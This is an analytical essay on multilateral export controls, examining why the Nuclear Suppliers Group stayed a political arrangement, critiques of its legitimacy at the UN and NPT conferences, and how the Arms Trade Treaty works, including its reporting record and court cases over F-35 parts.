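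The members put off publication again in spring 1977 and agreed to it that September. American officials had been reluctant to publish guidelines without full-scope safeguards, but a State Department telegram lists several reasons for changing course. Publication would answer criticism from Congress and reassure the Dutch and the Swedes, who were uneasy about the secrecy. It would also weaken the charge that the suppliers were a "secret cartel" and make outsiders less likely to imagine that the group's decisions were stricter than they were. France had wanted to avoid such suspicion, but the secrecy had encouraged it.

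Each member government stated its commitment as its own policy, rather than joining the others in a declaration. In January 1978 the British government told Parliament that it had sent the documents to the IAEA, explaining that it would "act in accordance with the principles" in them when it considered exports. It understood that other members had done much the same (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 January 1978 vol 941 c828W*, 1978). The IAEA made the guidelines public in February.

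### No recorded proposal for an export treaty

None of these American and British documents records anyone proposing or refusing to put the suppliers' rules in a treaty. American officials sought "understandings" or "common principles" from the beginning. When the guidelines were ready, Elliott and Marcum explained that they would be common policies "adopted on the political level", not an international agreement.

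The officials did consider a treaty for a related problem. In its March 1974 plan, the National Security Council's committee recommended talks on the merits of an international convention for protecting nuclear material against theft and sabotage. Countries would make most of their plutonium themselves, so export conditions could not protect it. The officials also expected buyers to accept standards from an international body more readily than terms imposed by a supplier. They were interested in a treaty when the task needed buyers' consent, and in private understandings when suppliers could act alone. Sonnenfeldt and colleagues' advice to resist any attempt to amend the NPT fits this pattern and gives some support to the view that suppliers wanted to keep control.

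There is also indirect evidence that France would have refused a treaty. Giscard told Ford that France's policy towards the NPT was "not to join it but to follow the rules of it". In early talks, French officials told the Americans that they planned to impose some safeguards voluntarily, including on reprocessing plants that buyers might later build themselves. *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023) reports that the Americans were relieved but decided not to tell other governments, to avoid offending France. France seems to have been more willing to restrain its exports when it could present this as its own choice.

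But France did not object to treaties in general. It belonged to the European Community, whose founding treaties imposed far more legal duties than the NSG's guidelines would have. A treaty could also have included most of what Kissinger promised, such as unanimous decisions, exceptions, a right to withdraw and no enforcement body. Only his promise of confidential, informal meetings clearly favoured a political arrangement.

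The record therefore shows that France refused stricter rules, but its refusal of a binding agreement is only a plausible inference. French government files might settle the question, but the National Security Archive reports that French law has in effect closed records on nuclear matters to researchers indefinitely since July 2008.

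## Control by a few suppliers and the cost in legitimacy

The NSG's founders met without buyers partly because they expected buyers at a treaty conference to object. Critics of the supplier regimes see this as the general pattern, in which informality let a few strong suppliers write rules for everyone else without giving them a vote. If the critics are right, the suppliers gained control but weakened the regimes' legitimacy, meaning other governments' belief that the regimes have a right to set rules.

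### Power and informal agreements

In *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012), Koremenos explains how two scholars turned this suspicion into a theory. Cogan argued in 2009 that informal agreements give states authority in line with their power when governments can't formally acknowledge the differences between them. For example, a European runs the International Monetary Fund and an American runs the World Bank by convention, because a treaty clause reserving the two jobs would be hard to defend to the other members. Stone went further in 2010, concluding that informal arrangements exist mainly to serve powerful states and that formal rules generally protect weak ones.

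The supplier regimes look like a good case for this theory. Every party to the NPT has an equal say at the treaty's conferences, but very few can build an enrichment plant. If the suppliers proposed a new condition for selling one there, the conference of some 190 countries could refuse or ask for something in return. In the NSG, the suppliers need only one another's consent, and a buyer encounters the condition when it tries to place an order. Hibbs (2013) points out in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls* that the 1978 guidelines already went beyond the NPT. The members tightened the rules on enrichment and reprocessing again in 2011.

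But governments sometimes write inequality into treaties. The UN Charter gives five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council, and the NPT recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states while forbidding every other party to acquire nuclear weapons. So inequality alone can't explain why the suppliers avoided a treaty. The regimes are also much less tacit than the convention about the World Bank, since they now publish their rules and their members' names.

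Koremenos's own research also complicates Stone's contrast, because it concerns what governments deliberately leave out of treaties. In a random sample of 234 registered agreements, a third provided for punishing violators. Of the economic agreements, 46 per cent did so, compared with only 17 per cent of the security ones. The coffee agreements of the 1960s set out punishments in great detail, whereas the NPT has none, although a country could gain a lot by cheating on it. Koremenos thinks the possibility of punishment is implicit in such cases. If so, the countries able to punish decide when to do it, much as they would without a treaty.

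### How members choose members

The suppliers' control is clearest in their admission rules. When the NSG prepared its 1992 dual-use controls, a working group agreed the drafts at Interlaken in Switzerland, including a memorandum of understanding for governments to exchange. *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695*, a summary of a British letter reporting the result, explains that the memorandum let subscribing governments block the participation of "undesirable governments". Each of the twenty-seven countries that had agreed the texts would have a say over whether another country could join.

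Members had a practical reason to want a veto over who could join, since they would not want to send notices of refused licences to a government suspected of buying for a weapons programme. But they could also use the veto to keep out a commercial or political rival.

The suppliers' discretion has both helped and hurt India. In 2008 the NSG's members followed the United States and exempted India from their requirement of full-scope safeguards, though India had never joined the NPT. But in 2016 China rejected India's application to join the group, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. China has itself tried without success to join the other three main regimes.

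The 2016 decision fits poorly with Stone's theory. The United States supported India's application but could not get it approved, because the consensus rule gives every member the same veto. An informal arrangement like this protects the group's weaker members fairly well, but not governments outside it.

Elcano defends restricted membership by arguing that some governments would use a seat to obstruct decisions or pursue other political goals. None of the four main regimes ever aimed at universal membership, and Elcano thinks it would be unworkable. If every state joined and the consensus rule stayed, a government trying to build a bomb could veto export controls on the parts it needed. Majority voting would remove that veto, but buyers would outnumber sellers, and the sellers could stop attending.

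### Objections under the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Most NPT parties belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. Speaking for those parties at the NPT review conference in May 2026, Indonesia complained of undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, "including through non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). It based the complaint on Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

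In another committee on the same day, the Non-Aligned Movement stated the legal claim more precisely. It said that once a party has accepted comprehensive (full-scope) safeguards, suppliers should not restrict what it can buy, and that any such restriction is "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

The movement does not oppose export controls in principle. It wants suppliers to refuse all nuclear technology to countries outside the NPT that won't accept full-scope safeguards, a stricter rule than the NSG applied to India. The NSG's 2008 exemption let India buy without those safeguards, while countries that had renounced nuclear weapons still faced extra conditions on enrichment and reprocessing. Hibbs thinks the exemption broke the NSG's link to the NPT.

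Speier noted that Iran has made a similar argument against the NSG under the NPT and against the Australia Group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XI of that convention bars parties from maintaining restrictions on peaceful chemical trade among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations. Iran reads this to mean that a party that has declared its chemicals and admitted inspectors has kept its side of the bargain, and that a group that still refuses it goods is breaking the other side. Iran still makes the argument about the NPT. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, lists an Iranian working paper on Article IV of that treaty among the documents for the 2026 review conference.

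Suppliers can answer that both treaties also forbid them to help anyone acquire the weapons. Article IV makes the right to nuclear energy conditional on the treaty's ban on weapons, as the Non-Aligned statement acknowledges. If a supplier has good reason to think a pump is going to a weapons plant, neither peaceful-use article obliges it to sell the pump.

Non-Aligned governments and suppliers disagree about who should decide what a purchase is for. The Non-Aligned governments say the IAEA has sole authority to verify safeguards obligations, and they would accept its inspections as sufficient. Suppliers want to act on their own intelligence before inspectors find anything, which is reasonable given that inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War. But an honest buyer cannot appeal against another government's suspicion and may never see the evidence for it.

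### China's resolutions at the United Nations

Since 2021 China has taken these complaints to the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote. The resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. A second resolution with the same title (2022) got 94 votes in favour, though Elcano reports 88, possibly from an earlier committee vote. The third (2024) passed by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions.

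Support grew by 27 votes in three years, while the number of opponents stayed the same. Abstentions fell by only eight, so most of the gain came from higher turnout, which rose from 163 countries in 2021 to 182 in 2024.

The criticism of the regimes also became more direct. In 2022 the Assembly, as quoted by Elcano, noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist". In 2024 it added a complaint about coercive measures by individual countries and "the attempt to impose these measures through non-proliferation control arrangements". According to the committee report on the 2024 text, delegates voted separately on that paragraph and kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. They then approved the whole text by 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions.

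Some of the 15-vote difference is due to absences, but several governments treated the two questions differently. Brazil, Singapore and, surprisingly, Iran abstained on the paragraph about the regimes but voted for the resolution. India voted against the paragraph and abstained on the resolution. Countries seem more willing to endorse a right to peaceful technology than to condemn the regimes.

The votes don't divide neatly between members and outsiders, either. China and Russia sponsored the text, and South Africa and Brazil voted for it, although all four belong to the NSG. Elcano accuses some members of a double standard for belonging to a regime while encouraging criticism of it elsewhere. It says governments more often attack the regimes they don't belong to and keep quiet about their own. India's vote fits this second pattern, since India now belongs to three of the four regimes.

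The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that it again passed with a high vote, though he gave no figures. He linked the resolution to the rapid development of artificial intelligence and a widening technology gap between rich and poor countries, and criticised governments that abuse export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

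China's demands are more modest than its rhetoric. In the 2024 text the Assembly urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, wording very close to Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2026 text makes much the same demand, judging by the ministry's description in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). In 2024 the Assembly also encouraged further dialogue, perhaps leading to "guiding principles", and stated a preference in the preamble for "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". Elcano interprets China's initiative as a plan for a universal agreement on export controls, but the operative paragraphs never call for a treaty. Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations, so the critics have so far responded to the regimes' political commitments by proposing others.

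### The 2026 NPT review conference

The review conference was the sort of forum the critics ask for, where suppliers and buyers meet as equals under a treaty. It ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that the document criticize Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

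Export controls did not cause this failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022 as well. But the result does bear on what critics could expect from a treaty body that works by consensus, where they could block the suppliers' proposals and the suppliers could block theirs. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the dispute over peaceful uses was still open six months later.

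### Adherence, outreach and Resolution 1540

Defenders of the regimes reply that outsiders have other ways to take part. A government can declare itself an adherent or copy the control lists into its own law. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019) finds that a growing number of non-members do one or both. The regimes encourage this through outreach, including diplomatic visits, training for officials and help setting up a licensing system. Elcano adds that some governments that join in public criticism at the UN talk constructively when a regime's members approach them individually, away from pressure by their regional group.

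This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of exclusion. Elcano acknowledges that outreach is meant to win compliance with "rules in which they have not been involved". Suppose an adherent has a small industry making laboratory equipment. If the members tighten an entry on the list, the adherent, which had no vote on the change, must impose the new control on its own firms or give up its claim to follow the guidelines. Elcano suggests that members offer something in return, such as technology, investment or a place in supply chains. That would make adherence more attractive, but adherents would still have no part in making the rules.

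The suppliers' strongest reply rests on Security Council Resolution 1540. Brockmann describes it as the first export-control duty that applied to all states, and says it was aimed especially at terrorists. After its adoption, the regimes began to present their work partly as a public good that helps other countries meet this duty. A poor country with few engineers probably can't write its own specification for every valve and centrifuge part, but it can copy one that specialists have already argued over for years.

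Resolution 1540 makes export control a legal obligation for every state, which makes it harder to dismiss the practice as a suppliers' scheme, but it does not make the regimes more representative. The Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a veto, and it bound all other states without requiring them to ratify the resolution.

### What a treaty would cure

The complaint may arise because the regimes are not legally binding, because they exclude most countries, or because their rules treat countries unequally. A regime can have any one of these features without the others.

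| Instrument | Legally binding? | Who made it | Same rules for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Yes | An 18-nation committee led by the United States and the Soviet Union, then the General Assembly | No: five parties may have nuclear weapons |
| NSG guidelines | No | The suppliers | No: India has had an exemption since 2008 |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes | The Security Council's 15 members | Yes, for the duty to have controls |
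| China's resolutions | No | The General Assembly | Yes, on paper |

Critics of the regimes object to who belongs and whom the rules affect. The Non-Aligned governments call the regimes "non inclusive and targeted", and the General Assembly wanted them to be "transparent and inclusive". Critics rarely complain that the rules are not binding, which a treaty would change.

A treaty would not have to include the buyers. If the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group turned their guidelines into a treaty among themselves, buyers outside the group would face the same refusals, under rules they still had no part in writing. A treaty might have made an exemption like India's slower and more public, unless it gave the suppliers the power to grant exemptions.

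Opening the negotiation to everyone would deal with exclusion whether the result was a treaty or a political arrangement, because suppliers who are willing to share control could do so in either. Hibbs considers a global treaty on nuclear trade and sees two dangers. Governments might doubt the existing controls during the talks, and the talks might fail if the conflict is really about fairness and development. The NPT couldn't serve as the foundation, because India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside it. In his gradual alternative, the NSG's members would agree on the group's relation to the NPT, perhaps with a formal commitment reflecting Article IV, and hold one another to the guidelines.

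Unequal rules would be the hardest problem to fix by turning the regimes into treaties. The NPT is a treaty with nearly universal membership, yet governments have called it discriminatory since the 1960s. Many now say the nuclear powers have not kept their promises to disarm and share technology, which they made in return for other states forgoing nuclear weapons. Hibbs argues that the NSG may look illegitimate as long as the countries with nuclear weapons neither disarm nor share their technology. If he is right, much of the resentment of the NSG comes from the NPT, which it is supposed to support, and would persist under any new treaty among the suppliers.

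The power explanation seems right about membership but only partly right about legal form. The American advice in 1975 to keep reprocessing out of the NPT conference is good evidence that suppliers wanted to keep control. A closed political group was the easiest way to do that, but a closed treaty would have worked nearly as well.

### Whether resentment weakens compliance

The loss of legitimacy matters most if it leads countries to control their exports less carefully, as Hibbs thinks it does. He writes that many developing countries are unwilling to accept further restrictions, including trade controls, until the advanced countries meet their own obligations under the NPT. He also expects the NSG to attract more adherents if it becomes more credible and legitimate. This is plausible, but he argues for it without data on how countries with different views of the NSG enforce their controls.

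Some evidence points the other way. A government can apparently support criticism of the regimes at the UN and still follow their rules at home, at least on paper. Kazakhstan, an Australia Group adherent since 2015, co-sponsored the first of China's resolutions, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). In 2024 it voted to keep the paragraph criticising control arrangements. Albania and Montenegro opposed that year's resolution and became adherents the next year.

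Having a vote doesn't guarantee compliance, either. The breaches of the NSG's guidelines that Hibbs mentions were Russia's export of reactors to India and China's to Pakistan, and both sellers were full members with a veto. Commercial and strategic interests explain these sales better than any feeling of being excluded.

A handful of cases can't show whether resentment of the regimes leads countries to enforce controls less strictly. Countries with weak controls may lack money, trained officials or any industry worth controlling, and these are often the same countries that vote with China. Researchers would need to compare countries of similar wealth and trade to see whether the regimes' critics enforce controls less strictly than the others. The answer would matter a good deal for the NSG because many potential suppliers are outside it. Hibbs estimated in 2013 that perhaps 150 countries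 produced goods that could count as nuclear dual-use items, about three times the group's membership.

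## The Arms Trade Treaty: transfer controls in treaty form

A treaty open to any country could bring suppliers outside a regime under common rules. Governments have written one for conventional weapons, the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013. It sets legally binding conditions on exports of weapons from rifles to warships. The treaty shows that export controls can take treaty form, although the largest exporter, the United States, has not joined.

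Governments had tried at least twice before to control the arms trade by treaty. In 1919 they signed a convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, but the United States would not ratify it, and other producers would not restrain their firms while American firms stayed free to sell. A second convention, signed at Geneva in 1925, never entered into force because too few states ratified it.

### From a laureates' code to a vote

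The next attempts were political. Woolcott recounts in *Arms Trade Treaty* that the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed in 1991 to draw up guidelines for arms transfers, but serious disagreements ended the process by 1992. In 1997 a group of Nobel peace laureates led by Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, launched a code of conduct. The European Union adopted its own code the following year.

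The laureates' code was too strict for most governments. It would in effect have put an embargo on any country that failed a single test, such as promoting democracy or being open about military spending, according to Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground* (2014). In 2001 campaigners circulated a new draft based on states' existing obligations. Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of groups working on small arms began a public campaign for a treaty in 2003, and Britain endorsed the idea in 2004. In December 2006 the General Assembly voted 153 to 1 to study it, with the United States against and 24 states abstaining.

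The United States changed its position in 2009, after other governments agreed that the negotiating conference would decide by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *How to Reach Consensus on an Arms Trade Treaty*, an article written from the defence industry's point of view before the negotiations, describes this rule as critical to American support. The rule also helped bring in China and Russia. In July 2011 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly endorsed an "international instrument", a phrase that could equally describe a political document. The article suggests that China and Russia may still have had reservations, so the wording is slight evidence that some big suppliers would have preferred a text without legal force.

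The consensus rule then stopped the treaty twice. Abramson (2013) reports in *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* that the United States was the first country to prevent agreement on the last day of the July 2012 conference, and that others joined it. At a second conference, on 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Mexico proposed adopting the text anyway, arguing that the UN had never defined consensus. Russia intervened, and Woolcott, the conference chair, ruled that there was no consensus.

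In a supplier regime, the three objections would have defeated the proposal. But the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, had told the conference's president to report back to it. On 2 April 2013 it adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China, India and Russia were among those abstaining, and China said it did not want to set a precedent for bypassing consensus. The vote could not oblige any state to join the treaty.

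### Why Wassenaar and the codes were not enough

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 members in 2013, already covered conventional arms. Supporters of a treaty had different reasons for wanting one. Exporters with strict controls hoped that competitors would have to meet the same standards. Countries suffering armed violence wanted fewer illicit weapons to reach them, while importers wanted clearer recognition of their right to buy arms for self-defence. Woolcott adds that many governments were struck that international law regulated the trade in bananas more tightly than the trade in weapons.

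British and other European arms companies also supported the idea. They were already heavily regulated and, according to the Arms Control Association article, wanted a global benchmark instead of a patchwork of national rules. They also hoped it would make licences easier to get when they bought components from lower-cost countries.

Most of these aims concern who follows the rules, so a political code open to every country might have served them too. The best argument for legal force came from experience with such a code, the non-binding Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms that UN members adopted in 2001. Many African governments thought it had failed or left too much out, and saw a treaty as the remedy.

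### How the treaty works

Article 2 of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) lists eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Articles 3 and 4 extend the main export rules to ammunition for these weapons and to parts that could be assembled into them. The list contains no dual-use items. Each party must keep a national control list and a licensing system. Its own officials make the licensing decisions, much as in the supplier regimes.

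Suppose a company wants to sell attack helicopters to a government that is fighting a rebellion. Its licensing officials would work through the following steps:

1. Under Article 6 they must refuse if the sale would break a Security Council arms embargo or another international agreement that binds their country. They must also refuse if they know that the buyer would use the helicopters for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. No benefit from the sale can outweigh these prohibitions.
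2. If Article 6 does not apply, Article 7 requires them to assess whether the sale would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. They must also assess whether the buyer could use the helicopters in serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime.
3. They consider whether anything could reduce the risk, such as a joint programme with the buyer.
4. If an "overriding risk" of harm remains, they must refuse the licence.

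Nobody has settled what "overriding" means. Suppose the officials put the chance of serious misuse at 40 per cent. Switzerland proposed that a risk is overriding when the harm is more likely than not, so officials following that reading could approve the sale. New Zealand reads the word as "substantial", and its officials might well refuse. The United States, which fought for the word, seemed to want room to approve a sale whose security benefits outweighed the danger. The treaty's six language versions are equally authentic, but they differ on this term. Small Arms Survey renders the Arabic as "high risk" and the Russian as "absolute risk".

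Small Arms Survey concludes that compromise left the treaty with few unqualified obligations. The bans on breaking embargoes and other agreements only repeat duties that states already had. Some exporters wanted to promise no more than they were already doing, and small countries with no arms industry did not want to pay for elaborate licensing systems.

Article 13 requires each party to submit an initial report on its laws and then, by 31 May each year, a report on its arms exports and imports. Governments may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. The secretariat passes the reports to the other parties, but the treaty does not require anyone to publish them. It does not provide for inspectors, and disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

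Article 20 makes the text hard to change. Parties could not propose amendments until six years after the treaty entered into force, and may now consider them only every three years. If they can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority of those voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the states that accept it. With 118 parties, an amendment would take effect only after 60 had accepted it.

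Article 5 ties the treaty's minimum weapon definitions to those the UN used when the treaty entered into force. For the seven categories of major weapons, these come from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms trade. If experts later widen a category in the register to include a new kind of weapon, the treaty does not require its parties to control that weapon.

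Two negotiators doubted that formal amendment would do much and expected to work around the problem politically. Dell Higgie of New Zealand suggested that the parties could pass resolutions promising to "act as though new weapons or technologies were indeed included". Paul Beijer of Sweden thought that countries setting up new systems would copy existing lists, such as Wassenaar's, which were already broader than the treaty's minimum.

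### Who has joined

The treaty opened for signature on 3 June 2013, when 67 countries signed. It got the 50 ratifications it needed in less than 16 months and entered into force on 24 December 2014. Ratification was fairly quick, but agreeing on the text had taken more than six years from the Assembly's first resolution.

By August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties and 25 states that had signed without ratifying, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). After Colombia joined in January 2025, only Vanuatu, in December 2025, and Ecuador, in May 2026, had followed. Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026) puts membership at 93 per cent of states in Europe but only 23 per cent in Asia.

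France, Germany, Italy, Britain and South Korea are parties to the treaty. So is China, which abstained in the 2013 vote and joined in 2020. Russia and India have not joined. The United States signed in September 2013, but 36 senators had already backed a resolution against the treaty, and 34 can block ratification when all 100 vote. On 18 July 2019 the Trump administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party, though the secretariat still lists it as a signatory.

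Solmirano reports that 33 of the 50 largest arms exporters are parties to the treaty. That count overstates the treaty's coverage because it gives Portugal as much weight as it would give the United States, which is not a party. Many of the biggest importers are not parties either. Researchers for the ATT Monitor, which tracks compliance with the treaty, counted about 500,000 exported major weapons in the parties' public reports for 2024 but only 30,000 imported ones. They attribute the gap to importers that have not joined.

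### Reporting

Of the 115 parties that owed a report on their 2025 trade, 70 (61 per cent) had submitted one by the August 2026 conference. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026) compares this with 87 per cent for 2015. The steep drop between these rates may partly reflect timing, because some governments report years late and the older figures have had longer to rise. The table shows each year's rate at the first conference after that year and in August 2026.

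| Year of trade | Reported by the next conference | Reported by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% |
| 2023 | 57% | 72% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% |

On this fairer comparison, the reporting rate fell sharply in the treaty's first years and has since stayed between 54 and 64 per cent. The number of reports rose from 53 for 2015 to 78 for 2024, but membership grew faster.

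The contents of the reports have deteriorated more clearly. Governments withheld 8 per cent of the reports for 2015 from the public, and 30 per cent of those for 2025. China and Brazil both shared their reports for 2024 only with other parties to the treaty. In 2013 the Dutch negotiator Paul van den IJssel had hoped that resistance to publication would fade, as it had for the UN register.

The ATT Monitor calls a report meaningfully transparent if it is public, separates types of weapon, names trading partners, distinguishes approved transfers from actual ones, and gives quantities or values. At the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), researcher Alexandra Marksteiner said that only 26 parties, or 23 per cent, had met this standard for 2024. The share for 2015 was almost half. ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) confirms that this is the lowest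 level so far. However, Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement to the August conference, reports that more parties than in the previous year separated types of weapon and distinguished approved transfers from actual ones.

Submitting an annual report is one of the treaty's clearest legal duties, but about two in five parties had missed the latest one. A legal duty evidently doesn't ensure compliance when nobody penalises violations.

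### The treaty in court

A treaty can also give people outside government rules to enforce. Campaigners tested this in the Netherlands and Britain, both times over parts for F-35 fighter jets.

A warehouse in the Netherlands supplies these parts to several countries. An open-ended general licence from 2016 allowed it to send them to Israel. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel responded in Gaza, the Dutch minister reviewed the licence and left it in place. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. They lost in December 2023, but in February 2024 an appeal court found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of international humanitarian law. It ordered the government to stop the deliveries.

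The Supreme Court overturned that order on 3 October 2025, while accepting much of the claimants' argument. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, explain that Article 7(7) of the treaty only "encourages" a government to reassess a licence when it learns something new. The minister therefore had no duty to reassess the licence but, having chosen to do so, had to apply the binding criteria and could not keep it if there was a clear risk. The claimants could invoke these rules because the rules exist partly to protect civilians.

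The Dutch Supreme Court's *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025) says the appeal court was wrong to judge the risk itself, because that task belongs to the minister. The Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence, and the export ban stayed in force during that time. PAX's *Crucial victory* reports that the government kept the ban after the reassessment.

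It is hard to say how much of this result is due to the Arms Trade Treaty. The "clear risk" test is stricter than the treaty's "overriding risk" test and comes from the EU's Common Position on arms exports, which is also legally binding. Legal form still mattered, because the Dutch decree on military goods forbids a licence where international obligations require refusal, and a Wassenaar guideline would presumably not count as such an obligation.

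A broader Dutch case asked the courts to stop all arms exports to Israel. The district court considered the treaty there too, as the Lieber Institute's *Dutch District Court Judgment on Military Support to and Trade with Israel* describes, but dismissed the case. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in November 2025. According to The Algemeiner's *Dutch Appeals Court Rejects Bid to Stop Arms Exports to Israel* (2025), it held that the claimants had not shown that the government routinely failed to consider how buyers would use the goods.

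In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel but exempted F-35 parts, arguing that withdrawing from the F-35 programme would harm national security and weaken American confidence in Britain. The Palestinian organisation Al-Haq challenged the exemption, relying partly on Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty. Parliament had never made the treaty part of domestic law, and British courts do not normally enforce such treaties directly. Tan (2025) explains in *R (Al Haq) v Business and Trade Secretary* that Al-Haq therefore also cited the government's own licensing criteria.

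On 30 June 2025 the court refused to let the claim proceed. The judges accepted that Israel might use the parts to breach humanitarian law, but called the question "a matter for the executive", as the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* reports. The Court of Appeal's *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025) records that Al-Haq was refused permission to appeal that November. A critic on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that the government's criteria expressly incorporated its duties under the treaty, so the government should have had to give a much more rigorous justification for departing from them.

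The Arms Trade Treaty bound both governments equally, but it helped claimants only in the country whose domestic law gave it effect. Judges there still left the decision about risk to a minister.

Outside the courts, several parties to the treaty have restricted arms exports to Israel, including Spain, Slovenia and Canada. Andrea Varisco, who leads the ATT Monitor, said at the report's launch that such decisions fit the treaty but that it was not always governments' main reason for making them. Switzerland, for instance, ruled out exports to countries fighting Iran on grounds of neutrality.

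### The charge that the treaty legitimises Western exports

Anna Stavrianakis, who studies the arms trade at the University of Sussex, thinks campaigners have misjudged what they won. In *Legitimizing liberal militarism* (2015), she argues that the treaty helps the United States and Britain present their arms sales as responsible. Both governments defended their exports in moral terms during the negotiations. Their national rules also exceed the treaty's standards, so they can cite those rules when a particular sale is criticized. Her examples are transfers to Egypt and sales between Western countries.

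*Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, a later article by Stavrianakis (2018), extends the argument to what the treaty leaves out. The treaty does not cover governments' purchases from their own arms industries, and it does little to curb high military spending. She also mentions Britain's arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which continued during the war in Yemen although Britain was a party to the treaty.

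Some of the negotiators' remarks support her. Thomas Countryman, who led the American delegation, believed the treaty required "no change in legislation or policy or procedures" in the United States. His British counterpart, Jo Adamson, said the treaty would build on Britain's case-by-case approach without changing it. The big Western exporters seem to have promised mostly what they were already doing.

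But governments could make this defence without the treaty. American and British ministers could point to their national rules before 2013, and still could if the treaty disappeared. The Dutch case also shows that outsiders can sometimes use binding rules to get a Western government's decision re-examined. Stavrianakis seems right about how exporters talk, but this doesn't show that they would face more scrutiny without the treaty. It also isn't an argument for a political arrangement, since the Wassenaar Arrangement gives the public even less basis for challenging decisions.

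### Comparison with the Wassenaar Arrangement

The two instruments overlap in subject but differ in almost everything else.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members in 2026 | 42, including the United States, Russia and India | 118, including China |
| Joining | Every existing member must agree | Any state may join |
| Items covered | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods and technology | Eight categories of conventional arms, with some rules for ammunition and parts |
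| Duty to refuse an export | None in law; each government decides | Yes, under Articles 6 and 7 |
| Reports on transfers | Confidential among members | Shared with all parties; each government decides whether to publish |
| Changing the agreed scope | Consensus | Three-quarters vote if consensus fails, binding only on states that accept |

The treaty's open membership helped bring in China, which is still outside Wassenaar. The United States and Russia have stayed in Wassenaar, perhaps because it imposes no legal duty on them and lets them veto any change. More information is made public under the treaty than under Wassenaar, but only because some governments choose to publish it.

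Comparing the treaty with Wassenaar does not show which legal form works better. The treaty is meant to reduce human suffering and stop illicit trade, so its supporters wanted as many countries as possible to join. Wassenaar's members want to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms and keep sensitive technology from certain buyers, and a smaller group of suppliers may be enough for that. If the treaty's text is vaguer than Wassenaar's lists, that may be because nearly 200 governments had a say in it. We also cannot compare how well members report, because Wassenaar's reports are confidential. Germany and France belong to both, so when either refuses a sale, the refusal is hard to attribute to the treaty or to Wassenaar alone.

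Governments use the treaty and the export-control regimes together. Wassenaar sent an observer to the treaty's August 2026 conference, where the parties asked a working group to continue discussing scope and national control lists, taking the existing regimes' lists into account. The treaty legally requires each party to have a control list, but a country writing its first one will find most of the technical detail in Wassenaar's list.

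## Whether avoiding ratification explains the choice

As with CoCom, a wish to avoid the US Senate can't by itself explain why the supplier regimes lack legal force, because a president can often make a binding executive agreement instead of a treaty. Cases like the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Senate never approved, may still suggest that governments kept the regimes informal to avoid a vote in a legislature.

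### The American routes to an agreement

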